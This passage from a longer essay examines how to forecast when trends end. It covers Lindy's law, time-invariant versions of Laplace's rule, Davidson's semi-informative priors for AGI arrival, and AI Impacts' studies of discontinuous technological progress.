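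Under the mean version, a seven-year-old trend has a (7/9)², or 60%, chance of lasting another two years, and its median remaining life is 2.9 years. A reader who took "on average" literally would therefore put the chance of the trend ending within two years at 40%, nearly double Alexander's 22%. Balbi and Grimaldi (2024) draw the same distinction in *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law*, where they use the law to model how long signals from extraterrestrial technology might last.

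### Laplace's rule without an arbitrary unit of time

Laplace's rule gives almost the same figure, 20% with a year as each trial and 22.0% with a month. The choice of unit makes little difference here but can make a much larger one.

In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) imagine a region that has had no earthquake for ten years and ask for the chance that the next ten years will also be quiet. One seismologist treats the decade as a single trial and gets 2/3. Another treats it as ten yearly trials and multiplies 11/12 × 12/13 × … × 20/21 to get 11/21, or 52%. Dividing the decade into *N* pieces gives (*N* + 1)/(2*N* + 1), which approaches one half as the pieces shrink.

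The seismologists disagree because they started from different priors without noticing. A uniform prior on the chance of an earthquake per decade makes a quiet decade 50% likely before any data. A uniform prior on the chance per year makes it about 9% likely (1/2 × 2/3 × … × 10/11 = 1/11).

To repair the rule, Sevilla and Erdil replace the chance per trial with a rate λ, the expected number of events per unit of time, and assume that events arrive independently at that rate. They then look for a prior on λ that does not depend on the unit of time. The only one is proportional to 1/λ. If *S* events occur in *a* years, the posterior is proportional to λ^(S − 1) × e^(−λa). For a given λ, the chance of no event in the next *t* years is e^(−λt), and averaging this over the posterior gives

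P(no event in the next *t* years) = (a / (a + t))^S

The formula fails when no event has occurred yet. With *S* at zero, it gives a probability of 1 that no event will occur during any future period *t*, because the prior puts so much weight on tiny rates that a record without events cannot outweigh it. Sevilla and Erdil therefore add one imaginary event to the count. They justify this partly by applying Laplace's original rule to ever shorter intervals, which leads to the same answer, a/(a + t). This is Gott's formula, and it again gives a 7/9 probability that a trend unbroken for seven years will last two more. They also note that adding the event has the same effect as assuming that the observer was equally likely to look at any time.

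Including the imaginary event means assuming that very low rates are improbable. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the rule is a poor guide when there is good reason to expect a long wait, or when the forecast covers a much longer period than the record.

A Lindy effect can arise even when the hazard rate isn't constant. Ord considers a hazard that rises as a power of age, with an unknown scale that could be arbitrarily close to zero. A uniform prior on the scale still produces a Lindy effect in the long run, in the broad sense that a longer past implies a longer expected future. The hazard goes up each year, but each year of survival is also evidence that the scale is low, and the second effect is larger. If the hazard rises in direct proportion to age, the survival curve ends up falling as 1/*T*², which would put a seven-year-old trend's chance of ending within two years at 40%. If the hazard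 rises exponentially, as it does for people in later life, the Lindy effect disappears. It also fades eventually if the forecaster is certain that the hazard cannot be below some minimum.

### Whether an age tells a forecaster anything

The physicist Carlton Caves argues that learning a trend has already lasted seven years should only rule out durations below seven. The longer durations should keep the relative probabilities they had in the forecaster's prior for how long such trends last. In the derivation above, by contrast, the factor of 1/T halves the probability of a 20-year duration relative to a 10-year one.

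Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, attributes the mistake to overlooking that a randomly chosen moment is more likely to fall within a long-lived phenomenon than a short-lived one. Balbi and Grimaldi's models of extraterrestrial signals show how strong this effect can be. In one model, signals start at a steady rate and last at least a year, and the probability density of their lifetimes is proportional to the inverse cube of the duration. About 95% of all signals last less than four and a half years, but 95% of the signals that astronomers detect last less than 20 years.

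Finding a trend in progress therefore multiplies the probability of each duration *T* by *T*. Finding that its age is *a* then divides that probability by *T*. The two factors cancel, so the only remaining effect is to rule out durations shorter than *a*.

The correction doesn't change Gott's formula, but it changes what the formula assumes. A forecaster who starts from 1/T and only cuts off durations below seven years gets no forecast, because the remaining probability is still infinite. To obtain a/(a + t), the forecaster has to start from 1/T², which makes a duration of 1 to 10 years ten times as likely as one of 10 to 100 years. Caves shows that if the starting time is treated as completely unknown, this is the only prior without a time scale in either the past or the future. Its hazard rate is 1/a, so a seven-year-old trend has an annual hazard of about 14%, which halves by the time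 the trend is fourteen.

Caves calls the usual Bayesian derivation "dead wrong", but whether he is right depends on what the 1/T prior describes. If it describes every trend that ever begins, he is right. If it describes the trends that a person finds in progress, it already includes the extra weight on long ones and the derivation works, as Caves himself acknowledges. In either case, the 22% depends on a choice of prior and does not follow from the randomness of the moment alone. Ord, who is much more sympathetic to Gott, also says that the argument depends heavily on "knowing exactly nothing" beyond the trend's age.

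### When a time scale is known

People usually know more about a thing than its age. Caves imagines someone who knocks at the wrong house and finds a woman celebrating her fiftieth birthday. Gott's rule gives her a 50% chance of living past 100 and a one in three chance of living past 150. He also imagines a prisoner who knows that a timer will release poison gas 30 minutes after it starts, and who wakes to find it has been running for 20 minutes. The rule gives a two in three chance that at least ten minutes remain, although the prisoner knows that exactly ten do.

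In 1999 Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to members of his department. Six were over ten years old, and Gott's rule gave each of them a 50% chance of living to twice its age. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of the six that it would not, at odds of two to one in Gott's favor. Gott declined, saying that he did not bet and that his rule applied only to a dog picked at random from the list. All six dogs had died by mid-2008, and Caves calculates that he would have won $6,000.

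Gott made predictions for the 44 Broadway and off-Broadway plays running on the day his article appeared. Ord reports that 42 of them had closed by 2016, all within Gott's 95% intervals. The intervals were also correct for about 94% of 313 world leaders. But they were extremely wide. For the musical *Cats*, which had run for 3,885 days, the interval extended from another 100 days to another 415 years.

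Ord also explains how the rule can be right half the time and still be useless for a particular case. Suppose that in every year of every person's life, someone estimates that the person will live for as many more years as they have already lived. The estimate is too low throughout the first half of each life and too high throughout the second, so exactly half the estimates are too low, whatever the distribution of lifespans. But the rule doesn't help with a person known to be 80, because nearly all the estimates at that age are too high. Gott's results with plays and leaders of many different ages therefore lend little support to a forecast for one trend whose age is known.

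Caves recommends building any known time scale into the hazard. The journal *Nature* was 123 years old in 1993, so Gott's rule gave it a 50% chance of lasting another 123 years. Caves instead assumes a constant hazard of one in 60 per year, because loyalty to an institution and its management change within roughly a human lifetime, and gets 13%. When he lets the hazard decline with age, but more slowly than in Gott's rule, he gets 31%. He does not defend these numbers, which depend on the 60 years he picked.

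The same approach can raise or lower the figure for AI. If growth regimes in technology end at a constant hazard, the chance of a break within two years is 10% if they last 20 years on average and 33% if they last five. Alexander says that people who model AI progress in detail expect the current rate of scaling to remain possible for another few years, because they know how data centers work and what they cost. Anyone who believes this estimate already has evidence about the time scale beyond the trend's age. The 22% is for readers who distrust those models and have no other estimate of the time scale.

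### Which event starts the clock

Even with no other information, the forecaster has to choose a start date for the trend. Alexander concedes that 2019 is somewhat arbitrary and mentions 2017 as an alternative. His companion post on Astral Codex Ten, *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, lists landmarks on the way to modern language models, several of which could also serve as the starting point. According to a comment published by Latent Space, people typically date the deep-learning revolution to 2012 and AlexNet, a neural network trained on two consumer graphics cards.

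| Event that starts the clock | Age in 2026 | Chance of a break within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network (1967) | 59 years | 3% |
| AlexNet (2012) | 14 years | 12.5% |
| Transformer, the design behind current language models (2017) | 9 years | 18% |
| Start of the scaling era (2019) | 7 years | 22% |
| First chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) | 4 years | 33% |
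| Models that reason at length before answering (2024) | 2 years | 50% |

Nothing else in the formula can offset a bad choice of start date, so the whole range from 3% to 50% reflects different opinions about what counts as the same trend. A forecaster could average over the candidate start dates, and equal weights on 2012, 2019 and 2024 give 28%. But the trend's age doesn't determine the weights, so the forecaster has to use judgement to choose them too.

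Alexander's own wording favors measuring the trend's age from a later start date, because he says that the median forecast for when a mysterious trend will change shape should be the "time since the last change". Some measures suggest that AI capabilities began to improve faster in 2024. If they did, the last change came about two years before he wrote, and his rule gives a 50% chance of another within the next two years. The seven-year figure holds only if the pace did not change in 2024 or if an acceleration does not count as a change of shape.

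Restarting the clock also discards the earlier record. Sevilla and Erdil's formula can use all of it, if we assume that changes arrive at a constant but unknown rate. One change in seven years, plus their imaginary event, gives a (7/9)² chance of no change in the next two years, and so a 40% chance of at least one. Their example is Chile, where seven years had passed since the last earthquake of magnitude 8 or more. From that fact alone, they put the chance of another within seven and a half years at 52%. Including the two earthquakes before it raised the figure to 62%, and using a list of fourteen going back to 1906 lowered it to 56%. The choice of prior matters much less with fourteen events, but nobody has a comparable list of breaks in the growth of AI.

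### Do people notice trends at random moments?

In the geyser example, the reader imagines walking past by chance. But people hear about technological trends after the trends have become large, and more people hear about them each year, so most of the people who hear about a trend may do so near its end.

But a growing audience does not by itself make an early end more likely. Suppose the number of people who know about a trend doubles every year for as long as it lasts. A trend that will last eight years and one that will last eighty then have equally large audiences in their seventh year. Someone who hears of a trend at that age has no evidence about which kind it is and, by Caves's reasoning, can only rule out durations below seven years.

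The moment when people notice a trend matters if it depends on how much of the trend's life is left. If people noticed trends only in the second half of their lives, a trend noticed at seven years old could not last beyond fourteen. That would eliminate half of the probability in Gott's distribution and raise the chance of an end within two years from 22% to 44%. Something like this could happen if people start to argue about sigmoids because they see growth faltering. In that case, the faltering is much better evidence than the trend's age, and the forecaster should use it directly. If people argue about sigmoids because AI has reached a level that frightens them, the timing depends on that level and need not indicate that the end is close.

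### Who owes a model

Alexander offers the 22% mainly as a challenge. He thinks anyone who claims that AI will never reach some alarming level must either present an explicit model or treat AI as a black box and explain why Lindy's law should not be the default. Those who present a model would need to estimate data-center growth and the speed of algorithmic progress, and explain where existing models, such as the AI Futures timelines model, go wrong.

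This demand is fair when a critic argues only that exponentials end. But a critic can reject the 22% without a model of AI, either by choosing a different starting date or by using a reference class that shows how long growth rates in other technologies have lasted. Caves's objection also applies to the default, because anyone who knows of a relevant time scale has a reason to abandon it.

The default also gives less support to forecasts of alarming progress when the alarming level is far away. A seven-year-old trend has a 78% chance of lasting two more years but only a 41% chance of lasting ten. If AI needs ten more years at the current pace to reach that level, then under Lindy's law the trend will probably break first.

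The trend could also break by accelerating, which would bring that level closer. Alexander mentions that AI systems might speed up their own development. The 22% covers every change of shape, and a trend's age can't be used to divide it between faster and slower growth. A forecaster who thought the two equally likely would put the chance of a slowdown within two years at 11%.

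## The arrival of AGI: Davidson's semi-informative priors

A forecaster who wants to know when a trend will break can look at past trends that ended. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has never arrived, so the record contains only failures. In 2021, Davidson nevertheless forecast its arrival in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, mainly from how long researchers had been trying to build it. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy published his report and a shorter summary. He defines AGI as software that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost.

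Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a meeting at Dartmouth College founded the field of AI. Once a year this person learns how many people work on AI, how much computing they use, and whether AGI exists yet. The person knows that science has often reached ambitious goals within decades, but knows nothing about how AI systems work or what they can do. Davidson asks what probability of AGI by the end of 2036 would be reasonable for this person. He intends the answer as a prior, to be updated on all other evidence.

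### Why Laplace's rule fails here

The plain frequency of success is zero in 65 years, counting from 1956 to 2020, which would make AGI impossible. Laplace's rule avoids this and gives a chance of 1/67 for 2021 and 16/82, or 20%, for the sixteen years to the end of 2036. (Davidson leaves out 1956 and counts 64 failed years, which makes no difference after rounding.)

The same rule that gives a sensible-looking 20% chance would have given the researchers at Dartmouth a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. Ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed that quickly. The high starting probability also inflates the later forecast, because Laplace's rule counts only the failures so far as evidence against AGI arriving next year. It leaves out the good reasons people had to expect difficulty before anyone tried.

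The rule's dependence on the unit of time is also a serious problem at the start of a record, although it hardly mattered for a trend several years old. The chance of AGI in the first decade is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with monthly trials. Sevilla and Erdil's time-invariant rule cannot fix this, because its formula makes an immediate arrival certain when the record has no length yet.

### The formula

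Laplace's uniform prior is a beta distribution, which means the probability density of the chance *p* is proportional to p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1). The parameters act as imaginary observations, α successes and β failures, and Laplace's prior sets both to 1. Davidson also uses a beta distribution but chooses other values for α and β.

Before any trial, the probability of success is α/(α + β), which he calls the first-trial probability. Each real failure adds one to β. If the first-trial probability is 1/N, then after *n* failures

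P(success at the next trial) = α / (α + β + n) = 1 / (N + n/α)

With α equal to 1, the probability that the next *k* trials all fail is a product in which nearly everything cancels:

(N + n − 1)/(N + n) × (N + n)/(N + n + 1) × … × (N + n + k − 2)/(N + n + k − 1) = (N + n − 1)/(N + n + k − 1)

P(success within the next *k* trials) = k / (N + n + k − 1)

Davidson's preferred first-trial probability is 1/300. After 65 years without AGI, the chance of AGI in the next sixteen is 16/(300 + 65 + 15), or 16/380, which is about 4%. Setting *N* to 2 instead of 300 gives Laplace's 16/82 again. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an illustrated guide to the report, mistakenly gives the first-trial probability as 4%, which is the forecast for AGI by 2036.

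### The four inputs

The first-trial probability measures how hard AGI seemed before anyone tried to build it. When α is 1, a first-trial probability of 1/N gives a 50% chance of success within the first N − 1 trials. A value of 1/300 therefore gives a median of 299 years and a 25% chance of success within the first 100 years.

Choosing the value this way also keeps the choice of time unit from changing the forecast. Suppose a forecaster decides that AGI had a 10% chance of arriving in the first twenty years of AI research. This requires a first-trial probability of 1/181 with yearly trials, or 1/2,161 with monthly trials. After 65 years without AGI, both give a 6.1% chance that it arrives in the next sixteen.

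The number of virtual successes, α, determines how quickly failures lower the estimated chance of success. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and fifty years pass without success. With one virtual success, the annual chance falls to 1/150. With 0.1, it falls to 1/600, which Davidson considers too large a drop, because fifty failures are not surprising if the annual chance really is 1/100. With ten, it falls only to 1/105, which he considers too small a drop. He favors values between 0.5 and 1. At a first-trial probability of 1/300, varying α within that range moves the probability of AGI by 2036 only between 3.6% and 4.2%.

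The regime start-time is the date from which failures count. Davidson mostly uses 1956. Starting in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable, raises the estimate from 4.2% to 4.8%. Starting in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have been trying to automate their work since then, adds thousands of failures and cuts the estimate to 0.22%. But this gives a year of the Bronze Age the same weight as a year of the twentieth century, when there was a much better opportunity to build AGI. When Davidson weights each year by technological progress, using the growth of French income per person as a proxy, all the time before 1956 counts as only 139 modern years, and the estimate is 3.1%.

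The trial definition specifies what counts as one attempt, which can be a year or an amount of research or computing.

### Where the first-trial probability comes from

The first-trial probability matters more than any other input. Davidson estimates it from four reference classes, chosen so that some suggest high values and others low ones.

| Reference class | Evidence | First-trial probability | How informative he finds it |
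|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Eleven successes, with a median completion time of 75 years | Above 1/3,000; about 1/300 on a conservative reading and 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Two in history, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Other transformative technologies that researchers are now pursuing | Perhaps ten, of which he expects less than half of one per decade to succeed | Below 1/100 | Weakly |
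| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 open conjectures is solved each year | About 1/170 | Least |

For the estimate from transformative technologies, Davidson assumes that the chance of one arriving in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. Progress is far faster now than it was for most of history, so the annual chance today is higher than the one in several thousand that two such technologies in roughly ten thousand years would suggest.

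The reference class Davidson trusts most is also the one most exposed to selection bias. If AGI were a typical member of a group with a median completion time of 75 years, its first-trial probability would be 1/76. But the eleven examples in the class are all successes, and a fair sample would include projects that failed or are unfinished. Davidson adjusts for this by judgement and settles on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, which gives a probability of AGI by 2036 of between 1.5% and 8.9%.

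At the low end of that range, decades of failure barely change the probability. Someone who started at 1/1,000 would now be at 1/1,065. Davidson finds that the failure to build AGI since 1956 does not by itself justify a probability much below 5% for AGI by 2036. A lower figure would require a belief that AGI would take many centuries, or evidence from outside his framework.

### Counting researchers and compute instead of years

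AGI is more likely to be developed in a year when thousands of people work on AI than in a year when a few dozen do. Davidson therefore also defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years so far. This builds in diminishing returns, since each further 1% takes more work than the last. It also means a field growing at a steady exponential rate produces the same number of trials every year.

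To set the first-trial probability, he assumes that the figures based on calendar years are right for a field that grows at 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014. He estimates that AI research grows at about 11% a year, based mainly on counts of published papers. Each calendar year of AI research therefore counts as about two and a half trials. The period up to 2020 contains about 160 failed trials instead of 65, and the next sixteen years contain about 40 trials instead of 16. The chance of AGI by 2036 becomes 40/(300 + 160 + 39), or 8%.

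Faster growth therefore increases the number of both past failures and future attempts, but when the first-trial probability is as low as 1/300, the extra failures matter less.

For computing, a trial is a 1% increase in the training compute of the largest system so far. This requires converting between compute and research. Davidson bases the conversion on an analysis by the AI company OpenAI, which found that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given score on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, by a factor of 44 in seven years. That is about five and a half doublings, during which total researcher-years roughly doubled. He therefore counts one doubling of research as equal to about five doublings of compute.

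At this rate, a tenfold increase in compute counts as about eleven ordinary years of research. He starts from one dollar's worth of compute in 1956 and ends with GPT-3, the language model OpenAI trained in 2020 for about $4.6 million. The two are almost eighteen tenfold increases apart, which count as about 193 failed trials. If compute becomes a hundred times cheaper by 2036 and the largest training run costs $100 million, there will be another 37 trials, and the chance of AGI is 37/(300 + 193 + 36), or 7%. If the largest run costs $100 billion instead, the chance is 13%.

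His central figure for compute is 15%, higher than either, because he averages these results with others based on estimates of how much computation brains and evolution have used. In some of those, he counts failures only from when a training run first exceeds the computation a human brain performs in two weeks. AI developers passed that point so recently that there are very few failures to count.

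| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, with a start in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1.5% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

### The estimate for 2036

Davidson gives each of these versions a starting weight, then updates the weights on the fact that AGI had not arrived by 2020. A version loses weight if it made AGI by 2020 likely. For his central estimate, calendar years, researcher-years and compute start with 30% each, and the hypothesis that AGI is impossible starts with 10%.

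Davidson arrives at an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. His low estimate for 2036 is 1%, which assumes a first-trial probability of 1/1,000, leaves out compute and gives a starting weight of 20% to AGI being impossible. His high estimate is 18%, which assumes a first-trial probability of 1/100, mostly late start-times and a $100 billion training run. He chose all these weights by intuition.

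The weight on impossibility does the same work as the lump of probability that Haldane put on an exceptionless law. Here the law is that every attempt fails, and each failure supports it. How strongly depends on how easy AGI would be if it were possible:

| First-trial probability | Chance by 2036 if AGI is certainly possible | Probability in 2020 that AGI is impossible, starting from 20% | Chance by 2036, allowing for impossibility |
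|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 21% | 1.2% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 23% | 3.2% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 29% | 6.3% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 37% | 7.9% |
| 1/10 | 18% | 67% | 5.9% |

Someone who starts with a first-trial probability of 1/10 ends up with a lower forecast than someone who starts at 1/50. If AGI were as easy as 1/10 implies, 64 years of failure would be very surprising, so the failures are better explained by AGI being impossible. Davidson takes this as a reason to reject high first-trial probabilities, because a few decades without success should not convince anyone that AGI is probably impossible.

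### Does a first trial mean anything?

The first-trial probability is hard to interpret, because nobody in 1956 made an attempt that might have produced AGI that year. Davidson answers that the forecast does not depend on a real first trial. A first-trial probability of 1/300 is shorthand for a curve that puts 25% of the probability in the first 100 years and 50% in the first 299. A forecaster can ignore the trials and treat the curve as a prior over the total time, research or compute that AGI will take.

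The reply is mathematically sound and explains why cutting the trials into smaller pieces does no harm, but it helps less with choosing the curve. Someone with no idea how likely AGI was in its first year may have little more idea how likely it was in its first century, although reference classes provide at least some evidence about a century.

### A chance that changes from trial to trial

Under the formula, every trial has the same chance of success, and only the forecaster's estimate of that chance changes. But AGI was surely more likely to arrive in 1970 than in 1957, because researchers have to solve some problems before they can attempt others.

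To see how much this matters, Davidson built a version in which AGI requires several separate achievements, each with its own beta prior. He kept the chance of AGI within the first hundred years the same as in the original model, but the probability drops sharply in the early years and rises in later ones. For a first-trial probability of 1/300 in the original model, the 2036 figure rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred. A version in which the achievements must come in a fixed order behaves similarly. Davidson concludes that the choice of inputs matters far more than the shape of the model, and that a different shape would probably change the result by less than a factor of two, though he admits that his argument for this is not conclusive.

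The reassurance holds only if the forecaster doesn't know how many achievements are still missing. Suppose the forecaster knows that exactly three are missing, that they are independent, and that researchers have been attempting each since 1956. Even with Laplace's generous prior for each one, the chance of completing all three by 2036 is about 20% × 20% × 20%, or 0.8%. The chance would be the same if researchers had already completed 997 out of 1,000, because under independence, success with the others is no evidence about the last three. Independence is an extreme assumption, but the example shows that knowing a little about the remaining steps can change the forecast a lot.

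### Subjective reference classes

Davidson acknowledges that other people would choose different reference classes and interpret them differently, and that reasonable estimates from each class could differ from his by a factor of three or more. His own publications give different floors based on the record of ambitious technologies. The full report requires at least a 3% chance of success in a hundred years and gets a floor of 1/3,000, while the Open Philanthropy summary requires at least 5% in fifty years and gets 1/1,000. Reviewers suggested classes that would lower the estimate, such as the ancient ambitions of immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold.

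Davidson replies that several weak arguments can together narrow the range, and that using imperfect comparisons is better than ignoring them. This is a convincing argument against Laplace's rule, because its first-trial probability of one half is also a choice, and no reference class supports it. But the estimate is still imprecise, because the range from 1% to 18% reflects Davidson's view of which inputs are reasonable, and someone else's range could be quite different.

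The same difficulty affects any forecast of an unprecedented event. The formula would also give a positive probability every year to the coming of the Messiah or the discovery of the philosopher's stone. Davidson would handle such cases with a much lower first-trial probability, an earlier start and more weight on impossibility. These adjustments are sensible, but they all come from what people already know about the event. In the case of AGI, experts think it is feasible in principle, a well-funded field is trying to build it, and the human brain shows that general intelligence can exist. Forecasters cannot learn this from a long run of failures, which would look the same whether the goal was difficult or impossible.

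### What progress since 2021 can change

The framework leaves out what AI systems can do, which Davidson knew many people would consider the most important evidence available. In 2021 he thought this evidence lowered the chance of AGI in the next few years, because the systems of the time were far from matching people at running a company, writing a novel or doing scientific research. For readers who agreed, he suggested ruling out AGI before the end of 2025, which cuts the central estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%.

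Those years have now passed without AGI in his sense, so his central inputs imply a probability of 4.6% from the start of 2026. Most of the fall comes from having fewer years left, as the simple calendar-year version shows. Its forecast drops from 16/380 (4.2%) to 11/380 (2.9%) because only eleven attempts remain. The chance per year has hardly moved, from 1/365 to 1/370, because five more failures are weak evidence about the difficulty of something the forecaster expected to take centuries.

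The framework can also take in new figures for researchers and compute, but growth that has already happened can, oddly, lower the forecast. Suppose that the largest training run grew a thousandfold between 2020 and 2025 and will grow another thousandfold by 2036. At Davidson's exchange rate, each thousandfold increase is worth about 33 trials. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 33/(300 + 226 + 32), or 5.9%. If compute had not grown between 2020 and 2025 but still grew a thousandfold by 2036, the chance would be 6.3%. The forecast is slightly lower with the earlier growth because that growth counts as 33 more failures, regardless of what the larger systems could do.

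Davidson recognizes part of this problem. He notes that rapid growth in the number of AI researchers is a sign that earlier research went well, and that none of his models includes this evidence. The models also leave out evidence from any measure of capability. If METR's time horizons had stayed flat since 2021 instead of growing rapidly, the framework would give the same forecast, provided that the years, researchers and compute were the same.

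A forecaster can add this evidence afterwards, using Bayes's rule. A probability of 4.6% is odds of about 1 to 21. If someone judges the progress since 2021 to be ten times as probable if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it does not, the odds become 10 to 21 and the probability about 32%. I made up the factor of ten for illustration, and people disagree about the real factor mainly because they disagree about how far current systems are from AGI. The factor should also exclude any progress they would have expected from the growth in compute alone, since the prior may already include that growth.

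Davidson says his method is of little use when people can measure what fraction of the way to a goal they have come and how fast they are moving. The number of transistors on a chip, for example, has grown steadily enough to extrapolate, so forecasters don't need to count the years in which it failed to reach some target. People disagree about whether AI has a comparable measure. Rising benchmark scores show that systems are improving, but forecasters can use them to estimate a date for AGI only if they know which score corresponds to AGI.

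### The same prior for the end of a trend

Davidson's criticism of Laplace's rule also applies to Lindy's law. Like Caves, he points out that people usually know more than a thing's age. For example, a building that has stood for a month will probably stand for decades. Age becomes a good guide only when something has lasted much longer than anyone expected, because it then outweighs what people believed at the start. Likewise, as failures far outnumber *N* in his formula, the first-trial probability stops mattering and, with one virtual success, the forecast approaches Lindy's law.

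This suggests a different calculation for the seven-year-old trend in AI scaling, for which Laplace's rule gave a 20% chance of a break within two years. Each year is a trial, and a break is the "success". If growth rates of this kind have a median life of twenty years, the first-trial probability is 1/21, and the chance of a break within two years is 2/(21 + 7 + 1), or 7%. With a median life of five years, it is 2/(6 + 7 + 1), or 14%.

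Both figures are below Laplace's because a yearly version of his rule assumes a median life of only one year. The choice between them depends on how long comparable growth rates have lasted, which, unlike the arrival of AGI, a forecaster can look up.

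## How often past trends broke: technology records and world growth

A forecaster who wants to look up how long growth rates last needs a collection of past trends and a rule for deciding when a trend broke. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by the research group AI Impacts, comes close to providing both. The group worked on it until 2020 to find out how often technologies had leapt ahead of their past progress, and so whether AI is likely to do the same.

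### Measuring a jump in years

The researchers gathered about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly, partly by offering readers a bounty. They then looked for measures with usable historical data and found 38 trends in about 21 areas, including bridge spans, the brightness of artificial light and the speed of messages across the Atlantic.

*Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how AI Impacts measured jumps in a trend. At each data point, they estimated the past rate of progress, assuming a straight line or an exponential unless the data very clearly followed some other curve. They then calculated how many years of progress at that rate the new point represented, and subtracted the years that had actually passed. Suppose a quantity had been growing by 2 a year, stood at 600 five years ago, and is now 800. That is 100 years of progress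 in five years, a jump of 95 years.

The study counts jumps of at least ten years and calls those of at least a hundred years "large". Short or noisy records produce many apparent jumps, so a researcher also judged whether each jump clearly departed from an established trend, and the study calls those that did "robust".

| | All jumps | Large | Robust | Robust and large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of jumps | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
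| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |
| Trends with two or more | 14 | 10 | 4 | 2 |

Ten events produced all the jumps that were both robust and large. One was the arrival of nuclear weapons in 1945. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by the same measure.

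### Jumps and lasting changes

A jump is not necessarily a regime change, because the old rate of progress may resume afterwards. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Katja Grace (2020) also looked for lasting changes, and counts 15 trends out of 38 whose rate of progress changed sharply at least once. In 14 of the 15, a sharp change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but it is the study's closest equivalent to a count of regime changes.

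| Trend | Rate before the change | Rate after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books produced in Western Europe, after the printing press | doubling every 104 years | doubling every 43 years | 2.4 |
| Airspeed record, from 1956 | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year | 8 |
| Highest temperature of a superconductor, from 1987 | 0.41 kelvin a year | 5.7 kelvin a year | 14 |
| Land speed record, around the first jet-propelled car | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year | 91 |
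| Brightest artificial light, from the 1940s | about 0.5% a year | about 90% a year | 180 |

Every change in the table is an acceleration. The study looked for sudden advances, so it would not count a trend that stalled forever. Nor would it count a trend that stalled for a century and then caught up all at once, because the jump would only return it to the level the earlier trend predicted.

Some of the jumps were foreseeable. Ships held the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when two British airmen flew across at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Aircraft had been getting faster for years, but they could not affect the record until one could fly the roughly 1,600 miles without landing. A forecaster who followed aircraft range could have seen the jump coming, though there was no sign of it in the list of record crossings. Grace makes a similar point about the intercontinental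 missile, which has to travel extremely fast to cover the distance at all.

### Correcting for how the trends were chosen

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had a jump that was both robust and large. AI Impacts warns against applying this frequency to other trends, because its researchers deliberately looked for trends that might contain jumps. They describe the 32% figure as a loose upper bound.

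The true frequency is below 32%, by an amount that depends on how much more likely trends with a jump were to get into the sample. The odds in the sample are 12 to 26. If trends with a jump were three times as likely to get in, the odds among trends in general are a third of that, and the true frequency is 13%. If they were nine times as likely, it is 5%. Nobody has measured this factor. Grace reports that many suggested jumps turned out not to be jumps, and that the researchers found others where they were not looking for any, so people's hunches may not have been very good at picking out trends with jumps.

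The hazard rate also depends on whether jumps are counted per year or per data point. On average, the trends had 0.001 robust large jumps per year, or one per thousand years, but 1.4% of new data points were such jumps. For a technology that sets a new record every year, the annual chance of a jump is 0.1% by the first figure and 1.4% by the second. Many of the trends cover long periods in which little happened, and those years lower the first figure but are weak evidence about a fast-moving field.

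### Eleven breaks or none in the size of warships

The count of jumps also depends on which curve the researchers treat as normal. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) covers the Royal Navy's largest class of battleship from 1637 to 1876. It measures size by displacement (the ship's weight) and by tonnage (an old estimate of cargo capacity).

If the past trend is modeled as a straight line until about 1800 and an exponential afterwards, tonnage made eleven jumps of more than ten years and displacement made six. But a hyperbola also fits the data well, because one divided by the cube of tonnage fell in roughly a straight line. That line reaches zero in about 1869, when tonnage would be infinite. Measured against the hyperbola, neither series has a jump of more than ten years.

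| | Straight line, then exponential | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps of more than ten years in tonnage | 11 | 0 |
| Jumps of more than ten years in displacement | 6 | 0 |
| Size of the largest naval jump in tonnage (HMS *Warrior*, 1860) | 77 years | 9 years |
| Size of the jump in tonnage made by the civilian liner *Great Eastern* (1858) | 416 years | 11 years |

Part of the difference arises because the hyperbola predicts ships of any size by 1869, so no ship can be ahead of it by more than the years left until then. The *Great Eastern*, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, appeared eleven years before that date and so counts as only eleven years early. This limit does not explain the whole difference. HMS *Queen* appeared in 1839, so she could have been up to thirty years ahead of the hyperbola. She was less than ten years ahead of it, but 41 years ahead of the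 exponential.

The hyperbola eventually broke too. It implied infinitely large ships in 1869, but by many measures nobody built a ship bigger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years. A forecaster who chose the exponential would have met a series of moderate surprises, while one who chose the hyperbola would have met none until the curve failed completely. This is a practical case of Goodman's problem, because the two curves describe much the same past but differ in what would count as a change.

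The same thing happens with the time needed to travel around the world. In *Discontinuous Progress*, Sempere finds about four jumps if he extends past progress in a straight line. One of his curved models misses the date of the first cosmonaut's flight by only a year, but it would eventually predict negative travel times.

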